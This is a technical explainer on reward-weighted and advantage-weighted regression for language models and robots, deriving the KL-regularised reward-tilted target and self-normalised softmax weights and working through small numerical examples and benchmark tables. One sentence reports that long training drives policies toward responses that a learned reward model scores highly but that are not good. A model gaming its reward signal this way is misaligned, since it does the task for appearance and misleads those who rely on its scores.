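# Reward-weighted regression and self-normalised weighting of sampled language model outputs

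## Sampled responses, rewards and the distribution that training aims at

Reward-weighted regression trains a model on outputs that it or an earlier version of it produced. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each response a score, and training raises the probability of each response with a weight that grows exponentially with that score. In the self-normalised form, the training program divides each weight by the sum of the weights for the same prompt, so that they add up to one. The method lies between supervised fine-tuning, which imitates a set of responses and gives each equal weight, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn higher scores. The exponential weights follow from an optimisation problem with an exact solution.

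### Policies, log-likelihoods and KL divergence

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y = (y_1, …, y_T) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This probability distribution over responses is called a *policy*, written π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the model's parameters. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses actions based on the current state. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, with a reward that arrives only when the response ends.

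Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood of the response:

log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The sum of token log-probabilities is easier to handle than the product of token probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10^−30 but a log-likelihood of about −69. In the typical loss described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the program adds up a response's token log-probabilities and multiplies the total by one number for the whole response. Much of the difference between training methods is in how they choose that number. Supervised fine-tuning sets it to one for every response in a dataset, and so maximises the sum of the log-likelihoods.

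Comparing two policies takes a measure of how far apart they are. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. When p is the target of training and q the model, KL(target, model) is the *forward* KL, and KL(model, target) is the *reverse* KL. Supervised fine-tuning belongs to the forward direction: Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, splits the expected negative log-likelihood into the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, and the forward KL from the data to the model.

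The forward and reverse KL penalise different mistakes. The forward KL is infinite if the target gives some response a positive probability and the model gives it none, so a model that minimises it has to spread its probability over everything the target covers. This property is usually called *mass-covering*, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with the *mode-seeking* reverse KL, which penalises probability placed where the target has little. A model can give no probability to half of the target's good responses and still have a small reverse KL.

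### Rewards, and an example with four responses

A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores a response. It may come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer, or from a mechanical check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe using both kinds to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. A rule compared final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones, and a compiler ran code against test cases. They did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because long training tends to lead a policy to responses that such models score highly but that are not good.

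Suppose a model is prompted to write a short program, and the reward is the fraction of two tests that the program passes. The model writes four responses. The first passes both tests, the second passes one, and the other two pass neither, so the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.

The model that wrote the responses is the *sampling policy*, π_0. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), it is a fixed model taken straight after supervised fine-tuning. In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026), it is an older checkpoint of the model being trained, since large training runs often generate responses with out-of-date copies of the model. The mathematics of the target is the same in both cases.

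### Reward minus a penalty for moving away

The obvious aim would be to maximise expected reward and nothing else. The best policy would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spread it in any way over several that tie. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that it is unavoidable under the bare objective. There is a second problem when the reward comes from a trained model, which is accurate only for text like the text it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues give both reasons for adding a penalty on the distance from π_0. For one prompt, the resulting objective is

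J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π, π_0)

where the temperature β > 0 sets the price of moving away.

The maximum has a closed form. Fan derives it with a Lagrange multiplier, here μ, that keeps the probabilities summing to one. The function to maximise is

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_0(y|x) ) + μ ( 1 − Σ_y π(y|x) )

Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero gives

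r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_0(y|x) ) − β − μ = 0

and solving for π(y|x) gives π_0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. That factor has to make the probabilities add up to one, which fixes it completely:

π_β(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_0(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β )

Because the objective is strictly concave in π, this stationary point is the only maximum. The distribution π_β is the *reward-tilted target*, and Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the sampling policy's responses, is its *normaliser*. In the Bayesian reading of *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), π_0 is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π_β is the posterior. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the target depends only on differences in reward.

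To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that the four programs are the only possible responses, that π_0 gives each a probability of one quarter, and that β = 1. Then Z(x) is (2.718 + 1.649 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 1.59, and the target probabilities are about 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16 (they add to one before rounding).

| Policy | Expected reward | KL to π_0 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_0, each response 1/4 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
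| Always the first response | 1 | 1.386 | −0.386 |
| Reward-tilted target | 0.556 | 0.092 | 0.465 |

A policy that always writes the best program has the highest reward but the lowest J, because it is so far from π_0. The balance between reward and distance from π_0 depends on the temperature β.

A short substitution shows how far any policy falls short. Writing the reward in terms of the target and putting it back into J gives the identity in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026):

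J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_β)

The first term does not depend on π, so maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the target. In the example, log Z(x) is 0.465, and the policy that always produces the first response has a reverse KL of 0.851 to the target. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the −0.386 in the table. This policy's forward KL is infinite because it never produces the other three responses.

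### Policy gradients and GRPO

Reinforcement learning usually works in the reverse direction, using samples from the current model. *Policy gradient* methods draw responses from π_θ and average the reward times the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) to estimate how expected reward changes with the parameters. Implementations usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the mean reward for the prompt, which reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

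*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of K responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO raises the probability of responses with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. It clips the ratio of new to old probability to limit the size of each update.

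*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) links the tendency of such methods to settle on a single solution to the reverse KL. However, if the model can represent the target exactly, the forward and reverse KL both reach zero at the same policy. The direction therefore matters when the model falls short of the target, as finite networks generally do after finite training. Lambert notes that many training runs on reasoning tasks with checkable answers now switch off the KL penalty.

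### Why the target is out of direct reach

Minimising the forward KL instead would mean drawing responses from π_β and fine-tuning on them. The formula for π_β is simple, but it contains Z(x), a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens, and Guo and colleagues allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536. Zhao and colleagues computed an exact sum in a toy experiment to find the total probability that a small model, DistilGPT2, would produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. They had to limit the output to two tokens, and the calculation still took about 50,000 samples. Computing Z(x) in the same setting would be harder, because each of the roughly 2.5 billion two-token outputs would need its own reward.

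Generating from the target one token at a time also requires a sum like Z(x) at each step, though over only the possible continuations of the text so far. The target's probability for a next token is π_0's probability for it, multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over everything π_0 might write after that token, and divided by the same average taken before the token was chosen.

Some methods can sample from the target without knowing Z(x), but they have drawbacks. Acceptance–rejection draws a response from π_0 and keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The responses it keeps are exact draws from the target. It would keep about 59 per cent of responses in the four-response example, but the share can become tiny when good responses are rare and β is small. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that the method also requires a known upper bound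 on the weight. Markov chain Monte Carlo reaches the target through a long series of small random changes. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) describes it as less effective on complicated targets and instead uses sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights a set of partly written responses as they grow.

Another approach removes Z(x) algebraically. Solving the formula for the reward gives

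r(x,y) = β log( π_β(y|x) / π_0(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

and the last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it vanishes from the difference between two rewards. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses this to train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When each response already has a numerical reward, however, keeping only which of two was better discards information.

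### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. For any function f of a response,

E_{y∼π_β}[ f(y) ] = E_{y∼π_0}[ f(y) π_β(y|x) / π_0(y|x) ]

The ratio on the right corrects for sampling from π_0 instead of the target distribution. Here π_0 cancels, leaving exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), so the correction requires only the reward and Z(x), not probabilities from either model.

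Z(x) is itself an average over π_0, so the same K samples can estimate it. Replacing it with (1/K) Σ_j exp(r_j/β), as Chen, He and colleagues (2024) do in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, cancels the factors of 1/K and leaves

w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β), E_{y∼π_β}[ f(y) ] ≈ Σ_i w_i f(y_i)

These w_i, the *self-normalised weights*, are the softmax of the rewards, the same function that language models use to turn raw scores into token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues describe the general procedure, self-normalised importance sampling, as one of the simplest ways to draw approximate samples from a target known only up to its normaliser. Dividing by an estimated Z(x) makes the result slightly biased for any finite K, but the error disappears as K grows. *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that, for a finite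 set of candidates, the distribution that places weight w_i on each sample converges to the tilted target with probability one in this limit.

We now treat the four programs more realistically, as four samples from a policy that could have written countless others. The arithmetic is the same as before.

| Response | Reward | exp(r/β) at β = 1 | Self-normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.718 | 0.43 |
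| Second | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.26 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |

However, 1.59 is now an estimate of Z(x), and the weighted average reward of 0.56, compared with a plain average of 0.375, is an estimate of the target policy's expected reward. Sampling a fifth program that passes both tests would change every weight in the table. The target gives some probability to an excellent solution that π_0 writes once in a million attempts, but four samples will almost never include it, and weighting cannot account for a response that was not sampled.

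The function f is free. Setting f(y) = log π_θ(y|x) turns the estimate into a weighted log-likelihood, which an ordinary fine-tuning program can maximise.

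## Weighting the log-likelihood: from reward-weighted to advantage-weighted regression

A two-line proof shows that fine-tuning on a weighted log-likelihood trains a model toward the reward-tilted target without computing the KL penalty that defines it. The method comes from robotics, where researchers derived it differently and then found that it needed changes before it worked well with neural networks.

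### The weighted log-likelihood as a projection

The forward KL from the target to the model splits into two sums:

KL(π_β, π_θ) = Σ_y π_β(y|x) log π_β(y|x) − Σ_y π_β(y|x) log π_θ(y|x)

The first does not contain θ, so training can only change the second. Substituting the formula for π_β into the second sum gives

Σ_y π_β(y|x) log π_θ(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) E_{y∼π_0}[ exp(r(x,y)/β) log π_θ(y|x) ]

For a given prompt, Z(x) is a positive constant, so the policy that maximises the expectation on the right also minimises the forward KL. Fan proves this for language models and calls the result a projection, meaning that the optimum is the distribution with the smallest forward KL from the target among those the network can represent.

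The identity is easy to check when the four programs are the only possible responses and β = 1. The sampling policy π_0 has a weighted log-likelihood of −1.386, and the target has −1.295, the highest value any policy can reach. An overconfident policy that writes the best program 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time has a higher expected reward than the target (0.75 against 0.56), but its weighted log-likelihood is −1.472, lower than π_0's. Each policy's shortfall from −1.295 is its forward KL from the target, which is 0.092 for π_0 and 0.177 for the overconfident policy.

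The proof requires the responses to be sampled from the same π_0 that appears in the target. If they were sampled from another policy μ, the same weights would train the model towards a distribution proportional to μ(y|x) exp(r/β).

Training also covers many prompts, and Z(x) differs between them. Minimising the average forward KL over prompts requires weights of exp(r/β)/Z(x). Leaving out Z(x) weights each prompt in proportion to it, so prompts that π_0 already answers well have more influence on training. The optimum would be the same for a model that could match every target exactly, but a finite network has to trade off some prompts against others. Self-normalised weights divide by an estimate of Z(x).

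### Rewards treated as probabilities

The weighted log-likelihood first appeared in expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977 for fitting models with unobserved variables. The E-step uses the current model to compute the probability of each value of the unobserved variables, and the M-step refits the model by maximising the log-likelihood weighted by those probabilities. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, connected EM to rewards by mapping the relative payoff procedure, which Hinton had proposed in 1989, onto a form of EM. They used the mapping to show that, in some circumstances, even a large parameter update is guaranteed to increase the mean return. Gradient ascent does not guarantee this for large steps.

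*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) gives the intuition for applying a method for unobserved variables to rewards, which the learner can see. The learner assumes that an imagined event called success, which is more probable after a high reward, has happened, and infers which actions probably led to it. If the probability of success is proportional to exp(r/β), the inferred distribution over actions is the reward-tilted target.

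### Reward-weighted regression on robot arms

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, turned this idea into a regression. They wanted the hand of a robot arm to follow a path in ordinary space, such as a figure of eight, when the controller can only command the joints. Many combinations of joint commands move the hand in the same way, and the reward is higher for those that depart less from a default behaviour. In the notation used so far, x is the state of the arm, y is a vector of motor commands and r is the immediate reward.

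EM requires rewards that behave like probabilities, so a transformation u first makes them non-negative. Peters and Schaal approximate the expected transformed reward by a sum over n sampled pairs of state and command, Σ_i π_θ(y_i|x_i) u(r_i). The logarithm of a sum is awkward to maximise. They multiply and divide each term by a number q_i, where the q_i are positive and add up to one, and apply Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

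log Σ_i π_θ(y_i|x_i) u(r_i) ≥ Σ_i q_i [ log π_θ(y_i|x_i) + log u(r_i) − log q_i ]

The E-step chooses the q_i that make the right-hand side as large as possible for the current policy, which plays the role of π_0. A Lagrange multiplier gives q_i proportional to π_0(y_i|x_i) u(r_i), and at that choice the two sides are equal. Commands that π_0 favours already turn up more often among its samples, so the sample frequencies take the place of the factor π_0(y_i|x_i), and what remains is

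q_i = u(r_i) / Σ_j u(r_j)

With u(r) = exp(r/β), these are the self-normalised weights w_i, so reward-weighted regression included the division by the sum from the start. Peters and Schaal summed over samples from different states, whereas a language-model group consists of several responses to one prompt. Their u was τ exp(−τr) for positive r, which falls as r rises, so r is in effect a quantity to minimise. Their algorithm adjusted τ as it learned.

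The M-step holds the q_i fixed and maximises Σ_i q_i log π_θ(y_i|x_i), the only part of the bound that contains θ. Peters and Schaal used a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a linear function of features φ(x) of the state. The log-density of a Gaussian is a negative squared distance plus a constant, so the M-step becomes weighted least squares, with the exact solution

θ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY

where the rows of Φ are the features of the sampled states, the rows of Y are the commands and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. Multiplying W by any constant leaves this θ unchanged, so the normalisation has no effect on the mean command. It does matter for the noise level, which the algorithm sets to the weighted average of the squared errors. A neural network has no such formula and takes gradient steps instead, and the scale of the weights then affects the size of each step.

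The bound also explains the guarantee that the expected transformed reward cannot fall, however far the parameters move, if both steps are exact. After the E-step, the bound equals the true objective at the current parameters. The M-step never lowers the bound, and the objective at the new parameters is at least as high as the bound there. With a finite sample, the guarantee holds only approximately.

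Peters and Schaal tested the method on two simulated arms, a planar arm with three joints and a SARCOS robot arm with seven. They divided each arm's states into regions and learned a linear controller in each, which made the M-step exact. They trained the controllers first on data from random movements, then on the controllers' own noisy attempts. After about two hours of real-time training, the three-joint arm followed the figure of eight accurately, and its motor commands were almost identical to the analytically calculated optimum. After about six hours, the seven-joint arm tracked nearly as well, but its commands were further from optimal.

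### Repeated rounds

A similar bound applies to language models. For a reward that is never negative,

E_{y∼π_θ}[ r ] = E_{y∼π_0}[ r π_θ(y|x)/π_0(y|x) ] ≥ E_{y∼π_0}[ r (1 + log( π_θ(y|x)/π_0(y|x) )) ]

because any positive number z is at least 1 + log z. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the part that depends on θ is the log-likelihood of the correct responses, so ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raises a lower bound on expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) builds on a result of this kind and warns that the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the policy that supplied the data. Sampling afresh from the trained model makes it tight again.

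Sampling from the updated policy each round also changes the target. If each round matches its target exactly, the weights multiply, and after n rounds the policy is proportional to π_0(y|x) exp(n r(x,y)/β), the same as after a single round with temperature β/n. In the example with four possible programs and β = 1, the best program has a probability of 0.43 after one round and 0.91 after five. The KL penalty in each round only limits the distance from the previous policy, so the model can drift far from the original one.

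In the limit, all the probability goes to the best responses. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that a return-weighted version of the method converges to the best possible policy without function approximation, when the policy can take any value in any state. With finitely many states and actions, the error stays below a sequence that shrinks by a constant factor each round. The theorem does not cover language models, because they share parameters among all prompts.

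Another weakness of reward-weighted regression is that it gives every step of a sequence the same weight. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) identifies this as a limitation for models that turn noise into an image over many steps. In a text response, the method reinforces a wrong step in a successful proof as much as the step that solved it.

### From reward to advantage

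By 2019, reward-weighted regression had performed poorly with neural networks. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) kept the regression but changed the exponent and the source of the samples. In their multi-step setting, R(x,y) is the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards an agent receives when it takes action y in state x and then follows the sampling policy. The *value* V(x) is the expected return from x under the sampling policy, and the *advantage* A(x,y) = R(x,y) − V(x) measures how much better an action did than expected.

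The derivation starts from the expected improvement, which is the new policy's expected return minus that of π_0. This equals the expected discounted sum of advantages along the new policy's path. On average, the advantage of a step is the reward r_t plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. In the discounted sum, each intermediate value appears once with each sign and cancels, leaving the new policy's return minus the value of the starting state, which is the return π_0 would be expected to earn from there.

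The new policy visits states that π_0 may rarely visit, and how often it visits each state is unknown before training. Peng and colleagues therefore use the states visited by π_0, which is a good approximation while the two policies are close, and keep the policies close by bounding the average of KL(π, π_0) over states. This approximation is unnecessary if each prompt receives one complete response with one reward, because the model's responses do not affect which prompts come next.

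A Lagrange multiplier β for the bound turns the problem into the penalised objective of the previous section, with the advantage in place of the reward. The same differentiation gives

π*(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp( (R(x,y) − V(x))/β ) / Z(x)

The last step projects this distribution onto the network by minimising the forward KL, and the resulting objective to maximise is

E_{x,y∼π_0}[ exp( (R(x,y) − V(x))/β ) log π_θ(y|x) ]

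The constraint thus uses the reverse KL, while the fit uses the forward KL. The final expression also lacks the factor 1/Z(x), which Peng and colleagues drop although it varies between states. Subtracting the baseline V(x) limits the effect of this omission. Without the baseline, Z(x) would contain a factor exp(V(x)/β), and with their temperature of 0.05, two states whose values differ by 1 would differ in weight by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million.

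Two earlier, more complex methods use similar weights. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) maximises expected return subject to a bound on the KL divergence from the observed data, and obtains both the value function and the temperature by minimising a dual function. MPO, by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, learns a function Q(x,y) that predicts the return of any action, weights several sampled actions in each state by exp(Q/β), and then fits the policy by weighted maximum likelihood under a second KL limit. Peng and colleagues instead hold β fixed and learn only V(x), by regression on observed returns.

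In each iteration of their algorithm, the current policy collects about 2,000 samples and adds them to a replay buffer, which stores the 50,000 most recent samples, or about 25 rounds of data. The algorithm then takes 200 gradient steps on the value function and 1,000 on the policy, each using 256 samples from the buffer. Because the buffer mixes data from recent policies, the sampling policy is a mixture of them and the baseline is a weighted average of their values. Running every old policy from every state to measure its return would be impractical, so the algorithm uses the one return that the buffer contains for each state. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the exponentiated advantage but report that it works in practice.

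### Weight clipping

Exponential weights can grow so large that a single sample dominates a gradient step. Peng and colleagues cap each weight at 20, using min(exp(A/β), 20). With β = 0.05, the cap takes effect once the advantage exceeds 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15. An action with an advantage of −0.15 has a weight of 0.05. If advantages typically vary by much more than 0.15, the weighting is nearly the same as keeping the actions with positive advantage and discarding the rest.

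Clipping the weight at c is the same as clipping the advantage at β log c, because the exponential is increasing. The model therefore learns as if every result above the cap were equally good. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) clips the advantage before exponentiating, which also prevents numerical overflow, and then divides each weight by the batch average.

A fixed cap suits only one scale of rewards. *AWLS* (2026), which trains robot policies, notes that when tasks with different reward scales share one temperature, small advantages make unclipped weights almost equal, while large ones make them overflow or put nearly all the weight on one sample. It rescales the advantages in each batch to run from 0 to 1, so every weight lies between 1 and exp(1/β). This limits how concentrated the weights can get, but bad estimates of the advantages still favour the wrong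 actions.

### Benchmarks and ablations

Peng and colleagues compared their method with reward-weighted regression and several established algorithms on OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks, most of which involve teaching a body to move. The numbers below are the returns of the final policies, averaged over five training runs. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method, and SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a function that predicts the return of each action.

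| Task | Reward-weighted | Advantage-weighted | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-v2 | 181 | 5067 | 1161 | 5909 |
| HalfCheetah-v2 | 1400 | 9136 | 4920 | 9297 |
| Hopper-v2 | 605 | 3405 | 1391 | 2769 |
| Humanoid-v2 | 509 | 4996 | 695 | 8048 |
| LunarLander-v2 | 185 | 229 | 121 | – |
| Walker2d-v2 | 406 | 5813 | 2617 | 5805 |

On Ant-v2, the advantage-weighted policy achieved 28 times the return of the reward-weighted one. It performed close to or better than SAC on three tasks, somewhat worse on Ant-v2 and far worse on Humanoid-v2, the hardest of the set. SAC also needed fewer samples to learn. The reward-weighted results come from Peng and colleagues' own implementation, and they left MPO out of the comparison because they could not reproduce its published performance.

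The performance gap between the two regressions reflects several changes at once, so the ablations are more informative. Peng and colleagues removed one component at a time and found that the replay buffer and the baseline mattered most. Training on only the latest policy's samples made learning unstable, perhaps because 1,000 gradient steps overfit 2,000 samples. Removing the baseline also reduced performance noticeably. Replacing their return estimates, which relied partly on the value function, with observed returns did less harm.

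In tests with buffers of 5,000 to 500,000 samples, small buffers caused instability, while large ones made training steadier but slower. The penalty pulls the new policy towards the mixture in the buffer, which changes slowly when the buffer is large.

In a second set of tasks, simulated characters imitated motion-capture recordings, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. Reward-weighted regression matched the advantage-weighted version and PPO when a simulated dog had to trot, with all three reaching 0.86. On a humanoid cartwheel, it reached 0.03, against 0.78 for the advantage-weighted version and 0.76 for PPO. Peng and colleagues suggest that the humanoid's acrobatic skills are harder than the dog's ordinary gaits. A baseline and a buffer are therefore not necessary for every task, but these results do not show how to tell in advance which tasks need them.

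Since the regression only imitates actions in its data, it can also run on a fixed dataset. Peng and colleagues tested this with a million time steps per task from policies trained with SAC. The learned policies performed as well as or better than the ones that produced the data.

### One action per state

When each state occurs only once in the data, weighted regression teaches a sufficiently flexible network to copy the recorded action, whether it was good or bad. The objective contains a single term for each state, w log π_θ(y|x), which is maximised at π_θ(y|x) = 1 for any positive w, so the weight affects only how fast the network learns to copy the action. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, prove this for advantage-weighted regression and argue that it explains why the method needs large amounts of data.

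They built a small game to demonstrate the problem. The state is a row of N bits, and in each of five moves the player flips one bit, gaining a point for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing a point for the reverse. With more bits, the same state almost never appears twice. Advantage-weighted regression's score began to fall at eight bits, or 1,280 states, and at 20 to 30 bits it struggled to flip even one 0. Their alternative samples several actions in each recorded state, rates them with a learned Q function and averages the weighted terms. It still scored well at 30 bits, or about five billion states.

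A dataset with one response per prompt puts a language model in the same position, except that parameters shared between prompts discourage pure copying. Sampling a group of K different responses to one prompt changes the optimum, because their probabilities can sum to at most one. The best fit gives each response a probability of w_i, so a poor response gets a low probability even if the network can memorise the whole dataset.

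### When the baseline matters

The baseline was among the most important components in Peng and colleagues' ablation, yet it has no effect at all on self-normalised weights within a group. Like the target, these weights depend only on differences in reward, so subtracting the same number b from every reward for a prompt leaves them unchanged:

exp((r_i − b)/β) / Σ_j exp((r_j − b)/β) = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

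*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) trains a small language model with weights from a softmax over group-relative advantages. Subtracting the group's mean reward does not change these weights. If the advantages are also divided by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO, the weights change as they would with a different softmax temperature.

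The cancellation fails when the weights are unnormalised or when prompts share a normaliser. Suppose that β = 0.25 and that we add an easier prompt, whose four responses have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, to the prompt with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Each prompt's baseline is its mean reward, 0.375 for the hard prompt and 0.875 for the easy one.

| Weights | Hard prompt's share of total weight | Easy prompt's share | Best response's share within the hard prompt |
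|---|---|---|---|
| exp(r/β), unnormalised or with a shared normaliser | 27% | 73% | 85% |
| The same, with each prompt's mean subtracted from r | 73% | 27% | 85% |
| Normalised within each prompt, with or without a baseline | 50% | 50% | 85% |

The baseline doesn't change the ranking of responses within a prompt, only how much each prompt counts. Without it, most of the training weight goes to the prompt that the model already answers well. Subtracting the baseline gives a program that passes one of two tests about seven times as much weight on the hard prompt, where that score is above average, as on the easy prompt, where it is below average.

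Two algorithms from DeepMind fit this pattern. MPO samples several actions in each state and normalises within the state, so it can use Q without subtracting a value. *V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) adapts MPO to data from the current policy, using the actions taken and a learned V instead of Q. It normalises exp(A/β) over a batch of different states and keeps only the half of the samples with the highest advantages. It has to subtract V to make the states comparable, since otherwise an action in a high-value state would outweigh a better choice in a low-value one.

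Subtracting a constant from the rewards helps prevent overflow, even where the constant cancels in the normalised weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(r/β) overflows when r/β exceeds about 88, which happens at a reward of about 4.4 if β is 0.05. Subtracting the group's largest reward keeps every exponent at or below zero and leaves the normalised weights unchanged. With any baseline inside the exponential, the weights stay positive, so even the worst sample in a group contributes a gradient term that raises its own probability. Making a weight negative requires subtracting something from the weights themselves.

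## Over which samples the weights are normalised

A training program can leave the weights exp(r/β) undivided, or divide them by their sum over the responses to one prompt, by their sum over a batch of different prompts, or by the exact value of Z(x) where the reward allows it.

| Divisor of exp(r/β) | Influence of a prompt | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Proportional to Z(x) | One response per prompt |
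| Sum over the prompt's own group | Equal | Several responses per prompt |
| Sum over a batch of different prompts | Proportional to Z(x) within the batch | One response per prompt |
| Exact Z(x) | Equal | A reward with a known distribution under π_0 |

### The normaliser as a weight on prompts

Without a divisor, the program maximises the average of exp(r/β) log π_θ(y|x) over prompts and over responses from π_0. Multiplying and dividing each prompt's term by Z(x) turns this into

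E_x[ Z(x) E_{y∼π_β}[ log π_θ(y|x) ] ] = constant − E_x[ Z(x) KL(π_β, π_θ) ]

As noted in the previous section, each prompt keeps its target but counts in proportion to Z(x). A model that cannot match all the targets will mostly miss those for prompts with a small Z(x).

Suppose a very small model writes two programs, each with either a loop or recursion, but cannot distinguish the two prompts, so it uses a loop with the same probability p for both. The reward is again the fraction of two tests passed, π_0 uses each style half the time, and β = 0.25.

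| Prompt | Reward for a loop | Reward for recursion | Z(x) | Target probability of a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.5 | 31.0 | 0.88 |
| Hard | 0 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.12 |

The best p is the weighted average of the two target probabilities, with each prompt's influence as its weight. If both prompts count equally, p is 0.50. Without the normaliser, it is 0.79. This shift does not raise the average reward, which is 0.5 for every p, because increasing p lowers the reward on the hard prompt by exactly as much as it raises the reward on the easy one. The right style adds half a point of reward on either prompt. The easy prompt dominates only because its rewards start half a point higher, which multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4.

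The same effect appears when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the program fine-tunes only on the correct answers. The weight is then r, and its average over π_0's responses is the model's accuracy on the question. A question the model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time counts nine times as much as one it answers correctly 10 per cent of the time. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) describes this method as forward-KL training weighted by accuracy, with a systematic bias towards easier questions. It finds a similar form in reinforcement learning with binary rewards, including GRPO.

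With unnormalised exponential weights, the most influential prompts can be those from which the model has nothing left to learn. If every response to a prompt earns a reward of 1, the target is the same as π_0, yet at β = 0.25 each response has a weight of 54.6, compared with 1 for each response to a prompt on which every attempt fails.

### A baseline in place of the normaliser

Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) leaves out the division but subtracts a baseline from the reward. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, start from an objective with two KL penalties, one for moving away from the current sampling policy π_0 and one for moving away from a fixed reference model π_ref. If β is the total penalty and c the share of it that belongs to the reference model, the target is

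π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^c π_0(y|x)^(1−c) exp( A(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Projecting this onto the model by forward KL, with samples from π_0, gives each response the weight

( π_ref(y|x)/π_0(y|x) )^c exp( A(x,y)/β )

once He and colleagues drop 1/Z(x). The first factor holds back responses that have become more probable than they were under the reference model. With c = 0.1, a response whose log-likelihood has risen by 10 keeps 37 per cent of its weight.

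In each step, the algorithm samples K responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward to get the advantages. It then standardises the advantages, multiplies the two factors and caps the product at a threshold. The update averages the weighted gradients over the K responses, and the weights for one prompt need not sum to a fixed total.

The baseline removes differences between prompts in the general level of reward, but not in the shape of the reward distribution. In separate ablations by He and colleagues, β = 0.05 and a cap of 20 worked best. Peng and colleagues used the same values, so the cap again takes effect at an advantage of about 0.15, here measured in standard deviations. Suppose that one of four attempts at a hard problem succeeds and three of four attempts at an easier one do, and that π_ref and π_0 still agree. Every success then has a weight of 20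 and every failure a weight close to zero, so the total weight is 20 for the hard problem and 60 for the easier one. Group normalisation would give both problems the same total.

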